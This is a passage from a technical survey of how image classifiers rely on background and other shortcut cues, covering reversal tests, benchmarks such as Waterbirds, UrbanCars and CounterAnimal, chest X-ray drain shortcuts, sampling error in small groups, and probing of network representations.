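A control network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the class, varied in accuracy by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the correct object. It also scored 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next than a network trained on the original photographs. A network can therefore learn to handle pasted objects, though this one was less accurate on the original photographs.

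Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. One insect background led a network to classify about half of the non-insect objects as insects. An average gap can therefore hide some very misleading backgrounds. Both results need more caution, however, because trying many backgrounds on each object gives a network many chances to predict the background's class by accident.

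They also estimated that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly, counting those it got right in the original but wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. Pasting can also cause these errors, so the true share is probably lower.

### Swapping backgrounds between groups of breeds

Generating the whole picture avoids the edges left by cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background. Lynch and colleagues made their dog pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using descriptions that varied the fur, pose and time of day as well as the breed and place. They then removed pictures in which a captioning program did not detect a dog.

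The three tests described earlier are one-to-one, meaning each breed has its own usual background. Spawrious also has three many-to-many tests, in which two breeds share two backgrounds. In one of them, the training set shows every bulldog and dachshund in a jungle or on dirt, and every labrador and corgi in snow or on a beach. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. Lynch and colleagues compare this to two groups of animals that exchange territories in winter.

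The table gives the test accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. They were 98% to 99% accurate on new images with the training backgrounds.

| Network | Type of test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

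Across the three difficulty levels, ResNet-50 averaged about 75% on the one-to-one tests and 65% on the many-to-many tests. But the easy many-to-many test was easier than any one-to-one test. Lynch and colleagues set the levels according to how well ordinarily trained networks did, so the names don't explain why one test is harder than another. ResNet-50 even did worse on the medium many-to-many test than on the hard one.

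A network could do very well in many-to-many training by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose within the pair. Such a network would score 0% on the test because it would always choose the wrong pair. The actual scores show the networks also used appearance to tell the pairs apart, but not reliably.

The match rates also differ between the one-to-one and many-to-many tests, so the lower average does not prove that sharing backgrounds makes a shortcut harder to avoid. In the one-to-one tests, 97% of the dogs in one training set and 87% in the other have their breed's usual background. The remaining dogs, from all four breeds, share a single background, such as a beach, so a network has to use the dog's appearance to identify its breed. The many-to-many training sets have no such images. Their backgrounds always identify the pair of breeds, so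 a network never has to distinguish a bulldog from a labrador by appearance.

This is a match rate of 100% for the pairs. In Park and colleagues' experiment, conflict accuracy fell most steeply between match rates of 75% and 100%. Adding some many-to-many training images with a background shared by all four breeds would make the comparison fairer.

### When there is a second shortcut

Every test so far in this section has changed one background cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car on a background, with another object to its right. The classifier must tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, for example an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car. The second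 object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches the car type 95% of the time, independently of the background.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6% when the background and second object matched the car as often as in training. Its accuracy dropped by 15.3 points when only the background conflicted with the car and by 11.2 points when only the second object did. When both conflicted, it dropped by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate drops combined.

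This can happen, for example, if a network takes a majority vote among the car, the background and the second object. The vote is wrong whenever the background and the second object both conflict with the car, and right otherwise. A tester who reversed only the background would therefore find no drop in accuracy, even though the background influences the answer as much as the car does.

The ResNet-50 was less extreme, but its aligned-conflict gap for the background depended strongly on the second object. The table is calculated from the ResNet-50's scores.

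| Second object | Accuracy when the background matches the car | Accuracy when the background conflicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | 99.2% | 82.3% | 16.9 points |
| Matches half the time | 92.8% | 55.4% | 37.4 points |
| Conflicts with the car | 86.4% | 28.4% | 58.0 points |

All three gaps describe the same network. A test that reverses only the background therefore measures the background's effect with the other cues left as they are in the test images. If those cues still point to the right class, the loss in accuracy may be much smaller than it would be in a place where several cues change at once. Testers should report whether other known cues changed and how, and reverse them in combination where they can.

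Reducing one shortcut can also increase another. The next table shows how far each network's accuracy fell below its accuracy at the training match rates.

| Training method | Background conflicts | Second object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| CutMix | 45.0 points | 4.8 points | 86.5 points |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
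| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 points | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |

CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a patch from another, made the network less sensitive to the second object but tripled its loss when the background conflicted. Group DRO with background labels reduced the loss from a conflicting background but more than doubled the loss from the second object. A test that reversed only the background would have made Group DRO look successful.

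Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers, each on images altered to disrupt a different cue, and combines their predictions. It had small losses in all three columns, but its designers have to know which kinds of shortcut to expect.

Some methods are designed to detect shortcuts without labels by examining what a network learns early in training. On UrbanCars, their results depend on the epoch used. After one epoch, the network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and with the second object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were close to 71%.

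#### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but the validation pictures do not. A ResNet-50 classified only 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. To test for the shortcut, the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation image to make a test set called ImageNet-W. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

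The rise for cartons is strong evidence that the network associates the watermark with that class, but this association may not account for the whole loss of 26.7 points. The average probability that the network assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Although a change in average probability does not translate directly into a change in answers, the difference suggests that many of the new errors were answers other than "carton". The watermark covers the middle of the picture, so it may also have hidden or distorted the object.

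Every model tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average, though newer and larger models lost less. The most accurate model, which had learned from 3.6 billion images before its ImageNet training, lost 3.1 points. Reversing the background-label correlation in ImageNet would not have detected any model's reliance on watermarks, because it would have left the watermarks where they were.

Reducing one shortcut seemed to increase others on ImageNet too, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered backgrounds lowered the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the gain in carton accuracy caused by the watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the 6-point increase corresponds to three images.

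### Whether the benchmarks agree

Researchers use many of these datasets as benchmarks for methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the benchmarks often disagree about which methods are best. They first compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both benchmarks, so the disagreement was not due to all the methods scoring about the same on one of them.

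Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training should produce different accuracies for different groups.
2. Different training methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

They checked the first two requirements with standard deviations, across groups for the first and across methods for the second. The third requires a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. For this they introduced a statistic called K, which measures how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

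K = log (P_reweighted / P_ordinary)

Each term is the probability that a network assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group. One network is trained normally, and the other is trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which discourages the shortcut. A large K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, while a K near zero means that the shortcut is not what makes the worst group difficult.

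K depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how easily the network can detect the cue, and how easily it can learn the intended task. Bell and colleagues checked this by altering the Waterbirds dataset. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

For each benchmark, they then measured how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks declined as the difference in K grew. The last column of the table gives this rate, which should be high for a valid benchmark.

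| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Decline in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

CelebA is a set of photographs of faces. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. It has the same K and the same decline in agreement as Waterbirds, so these results do not depend on anything specific to water and forest. NICO++ had a K of −0.47, which suggests that something other than a spurious correlation makes it difficult. That may be why a method that works well on Waterbirds can do badly on NICO++.

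ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. It comes from ImageNet-9, but Bell and colleagues describe it as the original version of the larger set of images from the nine classes. Their result therefore does not directly evaluate the comparison between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

K was also tested as a way to choose a method for a new dataset. Taking the best method from the benchmark with the closest K was compared with two ways of averaging over benchmarks, and it gave the highest worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets. This is modest support for K, since the differences were often small.

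The study judges benchmarks by how well they compare remedies, not by how well they measure reliance. A benchmark would fail the second requirement if every available method left a network equally dependent on the background, but it could still measure that dependence accurately. Similarly, a small difference between groups may simply mean that the network relies little on the background.

The third requirement still applies. If two reversal tests both measure background reliance, they should rank the same networks in roughly the same order, at least when the backgrounds are about equally easy to detect. The comparison behind K is also useful. If a reweighted network does no better than an ordinary one in the worst group, something other than the shortcut may be causing the errors there. However, K requires a background label for each image, and Bell and colleagues found it less useful when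 those labels were noisy.

### Other causes of errors on conflict images

Every bird in Waterbirds is a cut-out pasted onto its background, whether the background matches or not, so pasting cannot easily explain the large gap. Camouflage could still make some combinations harder than others, as with the sand-coloured camel on sand.

Pasting can also make a network look less reliant on the background than it is. If the cut-out is slightly too large, a duck pasted into a forest brings a thin rim of water with it. A network could use this rim to classify the conflict image as "waterbird" without recognising the duck, and the tester would count the result as correct. Testing the network on the rims pasted without the birds would show whether the rims alone are enough to predict the class.

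Generated images have no such rims, but they can have the wrong content. Lynch and colleagues' filter checked whether captions mentioned a dog, so it would not necessarily have removed a picture of the wrong breed. If the generator drew some breeds less accurately in unusual places, accuracy on the test images would fall for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

Wrong labels can also lower accuracy on conflict images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that some CelebA labels are known to be inaccurate. Suppose 5% of the birds labelled as waterbirds in a dataset like Waterbirds were really landbirds. A network that identified every bird correctly and ignored the background would score 95% on images labelled as waterbirds, both on land and on water. The wrong labels would make its worst-group accuracy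 too low but leave its aligned-conflict gap close to zero.

Pasting and wrong labels cannot explain most of the errors on Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group with the same cut-outs, so at least that share of the images can be classified correctly.

The small number of conflict images in training is a more serious concern because, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, so few images may not represent the wider population. They made new versions of standard benchmarks in which the training and test images of the smallest group differ more than usual, in some cases just by dividing the existing images differently. Existing methods for reducing shortcuts did badly on these versions. A low score on waterbirds on land could therefore be partly due to differences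 between the test birds and the 56 in training, for example in species or pose. A tester can check this by scoring the same test birds on water.

Delzer and Bender examined much smaller datasets in April 2026. In one, each picture shows a small red square, and the task is to decide whether the square is bright or dark. The brightness of the background matched the class in 98% of the training and validation images. The dataset had only 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each conflict group had 8 images for training and 2 for validation.

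An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 97.5% on the validation set, 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% in the worst group. If the network classified nearly all aligned images correctly, the balanced score implies an accuracy of about 2% on conflict images. Delzer and Bender plotted the network's answers for different combinations of brightness and found that its answers depended almost entirely on the background.

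The result was similar with photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise a smile and the cue was the opacity of a watermark in the corner. The network scored 94.0% on the validation set and 51.3% on a balanced test set. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, the network averaged 72.7% over the four groups. The difference fits the finding by Scimeca and colleagues that networks rely more on simpler cues, though the tasks also differed.

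Group DRO raised the balanced score for the squares from 51.1% to only 61.3%. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results on Waterbirds, but they chose their settings with a validation set in which each class appeared equally often on land and water. With two validation images in a group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true background labels with estimated ones, group DRO scored slightly higher, at 64.2%. They attribute such fluctuations mainly to the tiny validation groups.

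The same problem affects anyone who uses a reversal test to choose a model. They should choose the model using a large set of conflict images and report its accuracy on a separate set.

*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, November 2026) used Waterbirds, UrbanCars, Spawrious and ImageNet-9. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Wang and Lu compared matched pairs of images instead of group averages. They kept the bird or car fixed, removed or replaced only the shortcut using the original datasets' pasting procedure, and measured how much the network's score for its original answer fell. Differences between individual birds or cars cannot cause the drop, and the method can detect an effect of the background even when the network's answer stays the same.

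Wang and Lu also excluded pairs with obvious editing marks and pairs in which the edit changed other parts of the scene. A reversal test on pasted images could use the same check. But Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score by more than a set amount, because they wanted to trace the cue's influence through the network. A tester measuring how often a network relies on the background would also have to keep pairs in which removing the cue had little or no effect.

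## Natural photographs and medical scans

Pasting leaves marks on a picture, and Wang and Lu had to exclude pairs of images in which the marks were obvious. A tester can avoid this problem by using unedited photographs. People sometimes photograph cows on beaches, and a test set made up mainly of such photographs can weaken, remove or reverse the usual pairing of cows with grass. The cues in these photographs also appear in the images that a classifier processes in use.

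*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how a dataset was collected. Images that break the first kind are harder to find. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a new collection of bird photographs will show much the same pairing, and the tester has to search it for exceptions. But if only the waterbird pictures in a dataset have a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the class in that dataset alone, and pictures from elsewhere will break the pairing.

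If every image has a label for the cue, the tester can reverse the correlation by resampling. Suppose a tester has 1,000 new chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, each from a different patient. At hospital A, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 50 do, so a classifier that recognises the hospital can use it to help predict pneumonia. To reverse the correlation, the tester takes all 50 pneumonia patients from B and 117 of its other patients, so that 30% have pneumonia. From A, the tester takes 8 pneumonia patients and 159 others, so that 5% do. About 17% of the patients in the new set have pneumonia, as in the original 2,000, but the set has only 334 X-rays because B has no more pneumonia patients.

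Scoring the four combinations of hospital and disease separately would let the tester use all 2,000 X-rays and calculate the accuracy for any mixture of them. But the estimate for pneumonia patients from B would still be based on 50 people.

### Camera traps at new locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. Camera traps are fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off, and all the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background. The researchers trained a convolutional network on pictures taken on even days at ten of the places. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on odd days, and on pictures from nine places that were not in the training data.

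| Input to the network | Accuracy at familiar places | Accuracy at new places | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22.0 points |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.4 points |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. Each place has its own mix of species, and a network could learn that a particular hillside usually means a coyote. A new hillside is unfamiliar but doesn't suggest the wrong species, so this is mainly a diversity shift, and the drop is not a reversal loss. To look for the shortcut, a tester could use images from the familiar places and score only the species that rarely visit each one. If the network often mistook bobcats for coyotes on the coyote hillside but not elsewhere, it would be relying on the place to identify the species.

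Cropping removed most of the background and about halved the drop in accuracy in percentage points, which suggests that the background contributed. But cropping also made the animal larger in the network's input and raised accuracy at familiar places. The relative gap in errors did not shrink. With whole pictures, errors were 2.2 times as common at new places as at familiar ones, and with crops they were 2.4 times as common. Some of the gap must come from things other than the scenery. For example, some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, so the animal itself looks different from one place to the next.

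In a supplementary experiment, Beery and colleagues used four times as many images from each training place, but accuracy on crops at new places rose by only about 3 points. Detecting animals generalized to new places better than classifying them. A network that only had to draw a box around each animal had an average precision of about 77% at the training places and about 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the most confident result from each burst of pictures, average precision was about 85% at both.

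Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy can fall catastrophically when a network is used in a different region, both because the background changes and because the region has species the network has never seen. Researchers still use the pictures from the Southwest for tests of this kind. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti and lists poor light, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animal among the difficulties.

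### Animals in unusual surroundings

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, chose photographs by their backgrounds, whereas the camera-trap researchers chose places and accepted whatever animals appeared. They collected pictures from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept one background on which a classifier did well and one on which it did badly. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs in the easy group and 5,926 in the hard group.

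The classifier was a version of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures and their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short caption for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and picks the closest match. It recognised 97.6% of polar bears photographed on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

The table gives results for some of the other models. LAION and DFN are collections of captioned web pictures, and the numbers after their names are their approximate sizes. DFN is filtered more strictly than LAION.

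| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
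| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |

The 30-point drop in the first row is partly due to how the pairs were selected. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on an animal regardless of background, and is tested on 100 photographs of it against each of five backgrounds. The best and worst of the five scores will differ by about 11 points on average by chance alone. Wang and colleagues kept any animal for which the difference was more than 5 points, so chance may account for much of the difference in some of their pairs.

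The other models were not used in the selection, and they lost accuracy too. This is better evidence, but it is not conclusive, because a bear in an odd pose is hard for every model to classify. Greater model size clearly reduced the drop, which was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 points for the much larger ViT-bigG/14 with the same training data. Filtering the data also reduced the drop, but using five times as many LAION pictures hardly did.

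Wang and colleagues also conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models. Two models in the table have the same architecture and the same accuracy on the easy photographs, and the ImageNet model lost 10.0 points while the CLIP model lost 14.4. But the researchers had picked backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy, and backgrounds picked using an ImageNet model might give the opposite order.

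They also tested a few chat models. LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of a CLIP encoder to a language model, scored 40.1% on the easy photographs and 30.1% on the hard ones when choosing among 20 animal names. Tests of this kind on 2026 chat models seem to be rare.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

A flamingo photographed in water is usually standing, and one photographed against the sky is usually flying. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that differences like this and confusion between similar animals explain many of the errors on CounterAnimal.

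They divided each picture into regions with similar content and hid one region at a time from a CLIP model. They judged each region's importance by how much hiding it weakened the match between the picture and the model's chosen caption. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven. Those errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so the background would account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate.

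That figure is probably too low, because the method of Agarwal and colleagues shows where most of the evidence for a prediction lies, and a small part of the evidence can decide a close call. Suppose a model would narrowly recognize a jaguar from the animal alone, but the dry grass around it changes the answer to "cheetah". Most of the evidence for "cheetah" still comes from the jaguar's spots, so the method would count this as confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have been right on a different background.

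Many models may lose accuracy on the same photographs because they learned the same shortcuts, or because those photographs are harder for other reasons. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts existing images of each class by how strongly they show the cues that usually accompany it, then compares accuracy on images with strong and weak cues. Classes with large gaps for one model tended to have large gaps for others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. We would expect this correlation under either explanation.

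Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, provide more direct evidence because they controlled which background appeared with each species in training. They took two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal (bramblings and bulbuls, and ptarmigans and prairie chickens) and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. The background always matched the species in training, but the test also included birds on the other species' background.

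They then repeated this with encoders (the parts of the models that turn pictures into numbers) that they had first trained to ignore backgrounds. They pasted each of a large set of cut-out birds onto many random scenes, averaged the encoder's outputs for that bird, and trained the encoder to produce this average for every scene. On the unedited test photographs, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher with these encoders than with the originals, for both pairs of birds.

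In this extra training, copies of a bird differed only in their backgrounds, so the improvement suggests that backgrounds had caused some of the errors. Training on many more birds could also have helped by itself, but a control encoder that learned to classify birds from the same pasted pictures improved less on the test than the one trained to ignore backgrounds.

The same approach worked on vehicles from NICO++, the set of photographs of objects in different contexts. In training, all the cars were on grass and all the trucks were on water. Worst-group accuracy for CLIP rose by 30 points, even though the extra training included no trucks. Bell and colleagues had found signs that NICO++ is difficult for reasons other than a spurious correlation. Zaazou and Thomas created such a correlation by choosing which of its photographs to train on, so how well NICO++ tests background reliance depends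 on the photographs selected.

### Chest X-rays

In medical images, the cue often reflects where or how the image was taken. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality. A hospital identifier can work as a shortcut if one hospital sees far more patients with the disease than another. The classifier might then do well on new patients from both hospitals but badly at a third.

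Treatment can also leave a trace on a scan. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung itself, a risk that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described in 2020. Such a classifier would be least useful for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this on patients selected from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Their training set had one X-ray from each of 1,152 patients. Half the patients had both a collapsed lung and a drain and half had neither, so the match rate was 100%. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. They kept the weights of an existing image encoder fixed and trained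 a linear classifier on its output.

Worst-group accuracy averaged 33.3% over three training runs. It was 56.0% when the same kind of classifier was trained on data in which the four combinations were equally common. The difference suggests that the pairing in the training data caused much of the low accuracy, but the worst group was hard to classify even without it. For example, patients with a collapsed lung but no drain may have a milder collapse, which would be harder to see whatever the classifier had learned.

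An accuracy below 50% does not by itself show shortcut reliance here, because the below-chance argument applies to conflict images from both classes together, and a single group contains only one class. A classifier that answered "no collapsed lung" too often could score 33.3% on patients who had one, even if its predictions did not depend on drains. The accuracy for all four groups would show whether this had happened.

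There may also have been cues other than the drain. Fel and colleagues took the 120 visual features that best separated the two classes in their training images and used a language model to identify which were irrelevant to the disease. The features it flagged included drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image. If patients without a drain also tend to have no monitor leads, a low score for that group reflects the absence of both. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a difference in accuracy between groups does not show where the cue is in the image.

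The drain labels are also uncertain, because they came from an automatic detector. Any drains it missed make the shortcut look weaker than it is. For example, if 5 of the 25 patients listed as having a collapsed lung and no drain did have drains, a classifier that looked only for drains would get those 5 right and score 20% instead of 0%.

### Sampling error in small groups

With 25 patients in a group, each one is worth 4 points of accuracy. If a classifier gets 15 of the 25 right, its accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of about 10 points:

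√(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) ≈ 0.098

A method suited to small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 78%, so the classifier could do worse than chance on such patients or classify most of them correctly. A tester would need about 370 patients in the group to narrow the interval to 5 percentage points either side.

The two scores in the chest-drain experiment correspond to about 8 and 14 patients out of 25, with intervals of roughly 17% to 52% and 37% to 73%. The difference could be real even though the intervals overlap. Both classifiers were tested on the same patients, so comparing them patient by patient would be more precise if the worst group was the same for both. Repeating the training three times does not reduce the sampling error, because the test patients stay the same.

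Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward in small samples because it is the lowest of several uncertain scores. Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate in all four groups. With 25 patients in each, the lowest score will be about 61% on average, wrongly suggesting that the classifier is weaker in one group. Averaging the two conflict groups avoids this bias and doubles the number of patients behind the score, but it hides any difference between the two groups.

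Fel and colleagues selected 100 test patients from a pool of 65,240. Researchers who use pasted images, such as Zaazou and Thomas, can put every bird on every background, so they can make all the groups as large as they like.

### Selected and edited images compared

Both kinds of study find that models do worse when the surroundings are unusual, and for CLIP the effect is similar in size. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's original CLIP model on Waterbirds without training on that dataset.

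| Class | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The aligned-conflict gap on Waterbirds is about 13 points. On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's CLIP models lost between 13 and 24 points. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, because Waterbirds has two classes and the CounterAnimal test has 1,000. Waterbirds also shows the same birds on land and on water, while the two groups in CounterAnimal contain different animals, often in different poses.

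Another shared finding is that a perfect pairing in training is especially harmful. Zaazou and Thomas trained a classifier on CLIP's output for Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 61.6% at a match rate of 95% but only 24.5% at 100%. Park and colleagues found the same steep fall near 100% with artificial textures. The chest-drain classifier, trained on unedited images with a perfect pairing, did nearly as badly in its worst group.

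Waterbirds and the chest X-rays differ in how well a model can do once the shortcut is gone. In the worst group, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, while training on balanced data reached 56.0% on the chest X-rays. The shortcut may therefore explain much less of a low score on selected X-rays than of the same score on Waterbirds.

Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of generated background. CLIP's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average on the edited images than on the original photographs, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused part of this drop, as with the pasted objects of Xiao and colleagues.

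With selected photographs, the tester can instead match the two groups on other properties. For example, the tester could compare flamingos standing in water with flamingos standing on land, at a similar distance from the camera, which would remove the effect of flying. Each added condition shrinks the sample. If half of 100 photographs on the unusual background show a standing bird, and half of those are at the right distance, only 25 photographs remain.

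## What the network represents but does not use

Matching the photographs makes a comparison fairer, but accuracy on conflict images still measures only the network's final answers. A large reversal loss is usually good evidence that the network used the background. It is much weaker evidence that the network did not use the object, and it does not show that the network failed to learn to recognise it.

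Suppose a network adds up points for each picture and answers "cow" if the total is above zero and "camel" if it is below.

| Picture | Points for the animal | Points for the ground | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +2 | +3 | +5 | Cow |
| Cow on sand | +2 | −3 | −1 | Camel |
| Camel on sand | −2 | −3 | −5 | Camel |
| Camel on grass | −2 | +3 | +1 | Cow |
| Cow on plain grey | +2 | 0 | +2 | Cow |

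This network gets every aligned image right and every conflict image wrong, so it has the same reversal loss as a network that uses only the ground. But the animal affects every total, and the network would classify every cow and camel correctly against a plain grey background.

### Probes

Researchers can find out what a network has learned about the object by training a probe while keeping the network's own weights frozen, as Park and colleagues did. The probe predicts a property such as shape from one layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer's units produce for an image. If the probe predicts accurately on new images, the layer contains information about that property.

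Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each class and choose the class with the highest sum. A more powerful probe might itself compute the shape from activations that are little more than a copy of the picture.

Testing whether a layer contains shape requires probe images in which shape and background are unrelated. If every cube had a red wall, a probe for shape could score 100% by using the wall colour. Park and colleagues trained their probes on correlated images because they wanted to see which cue a new classifier would pick up, not whether the layer contained shape.

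Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. An untrained network with random weights still passes on much of the information in a picture, so a probe can score well above chance on it. Comparing probe accuracy on the trained and untrained networks shows what training added or removed.

### A cue that fades during training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes to study what happens to a cue when another cue predicts the label just as well. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images, with 100 versions of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and each image shows one shape at a random position and angle. They trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 on seven classes, and then trained linear probes on images in which shape, texture and colour were uncorrelated.

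Before any training, colour was the easiest property to recover from the upper layers, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could identify colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Probes recovered all three properties with accuracy above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two properties always went together, so either could predict the label. When the properties were shape and colour, probes recovered colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape much less well. The probes recovered shape better than texture when those two were paired. In both cases, the property that was easier to recover from AlexNet was also easier to recover from ResNet-50 and from the untrained networks.

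In some layers, the cue the network relied on less was harder to recover after training than before. When colour and shape predicted the same labels, shape became harder to recover in two of AlexNet's layers and in the last layer of ResNet-50 before its output. When shape and texture predicted the same labels, texture became harder to recover in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training also made properties that were irrelevant to the label harder to recover than in an untrained network, but not impossible. A perfectly predictive cue can therefore become harder to recover, much as an irrelevant one does, if the network does not need it.

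The result was different when only one property always matched the label and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images. The property that always matched was always easier to recover from the trained network than from an untrained one, unless recovery from the untrained network was already at the maximum.

A further experiment used 32 binary digits as inputs instead of images, and neither cue predicted the label perfectly. The hard cue depended on whether two of the digits differed, and it agreed with the label 90% of the time. The easy cue required only a weighted sum of the digits. A small fully connected network relied on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time. Once it did, probes could no longer reliably recover the hard cue. More powerful probes, with a hidden layer and a larger training set, did little better.

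A network can fail to learn a core cue, or lose much of the information about it that was present at the start of training. A reversal test cannot distinguish such a network from one that adds up evidence from the animal and the background.

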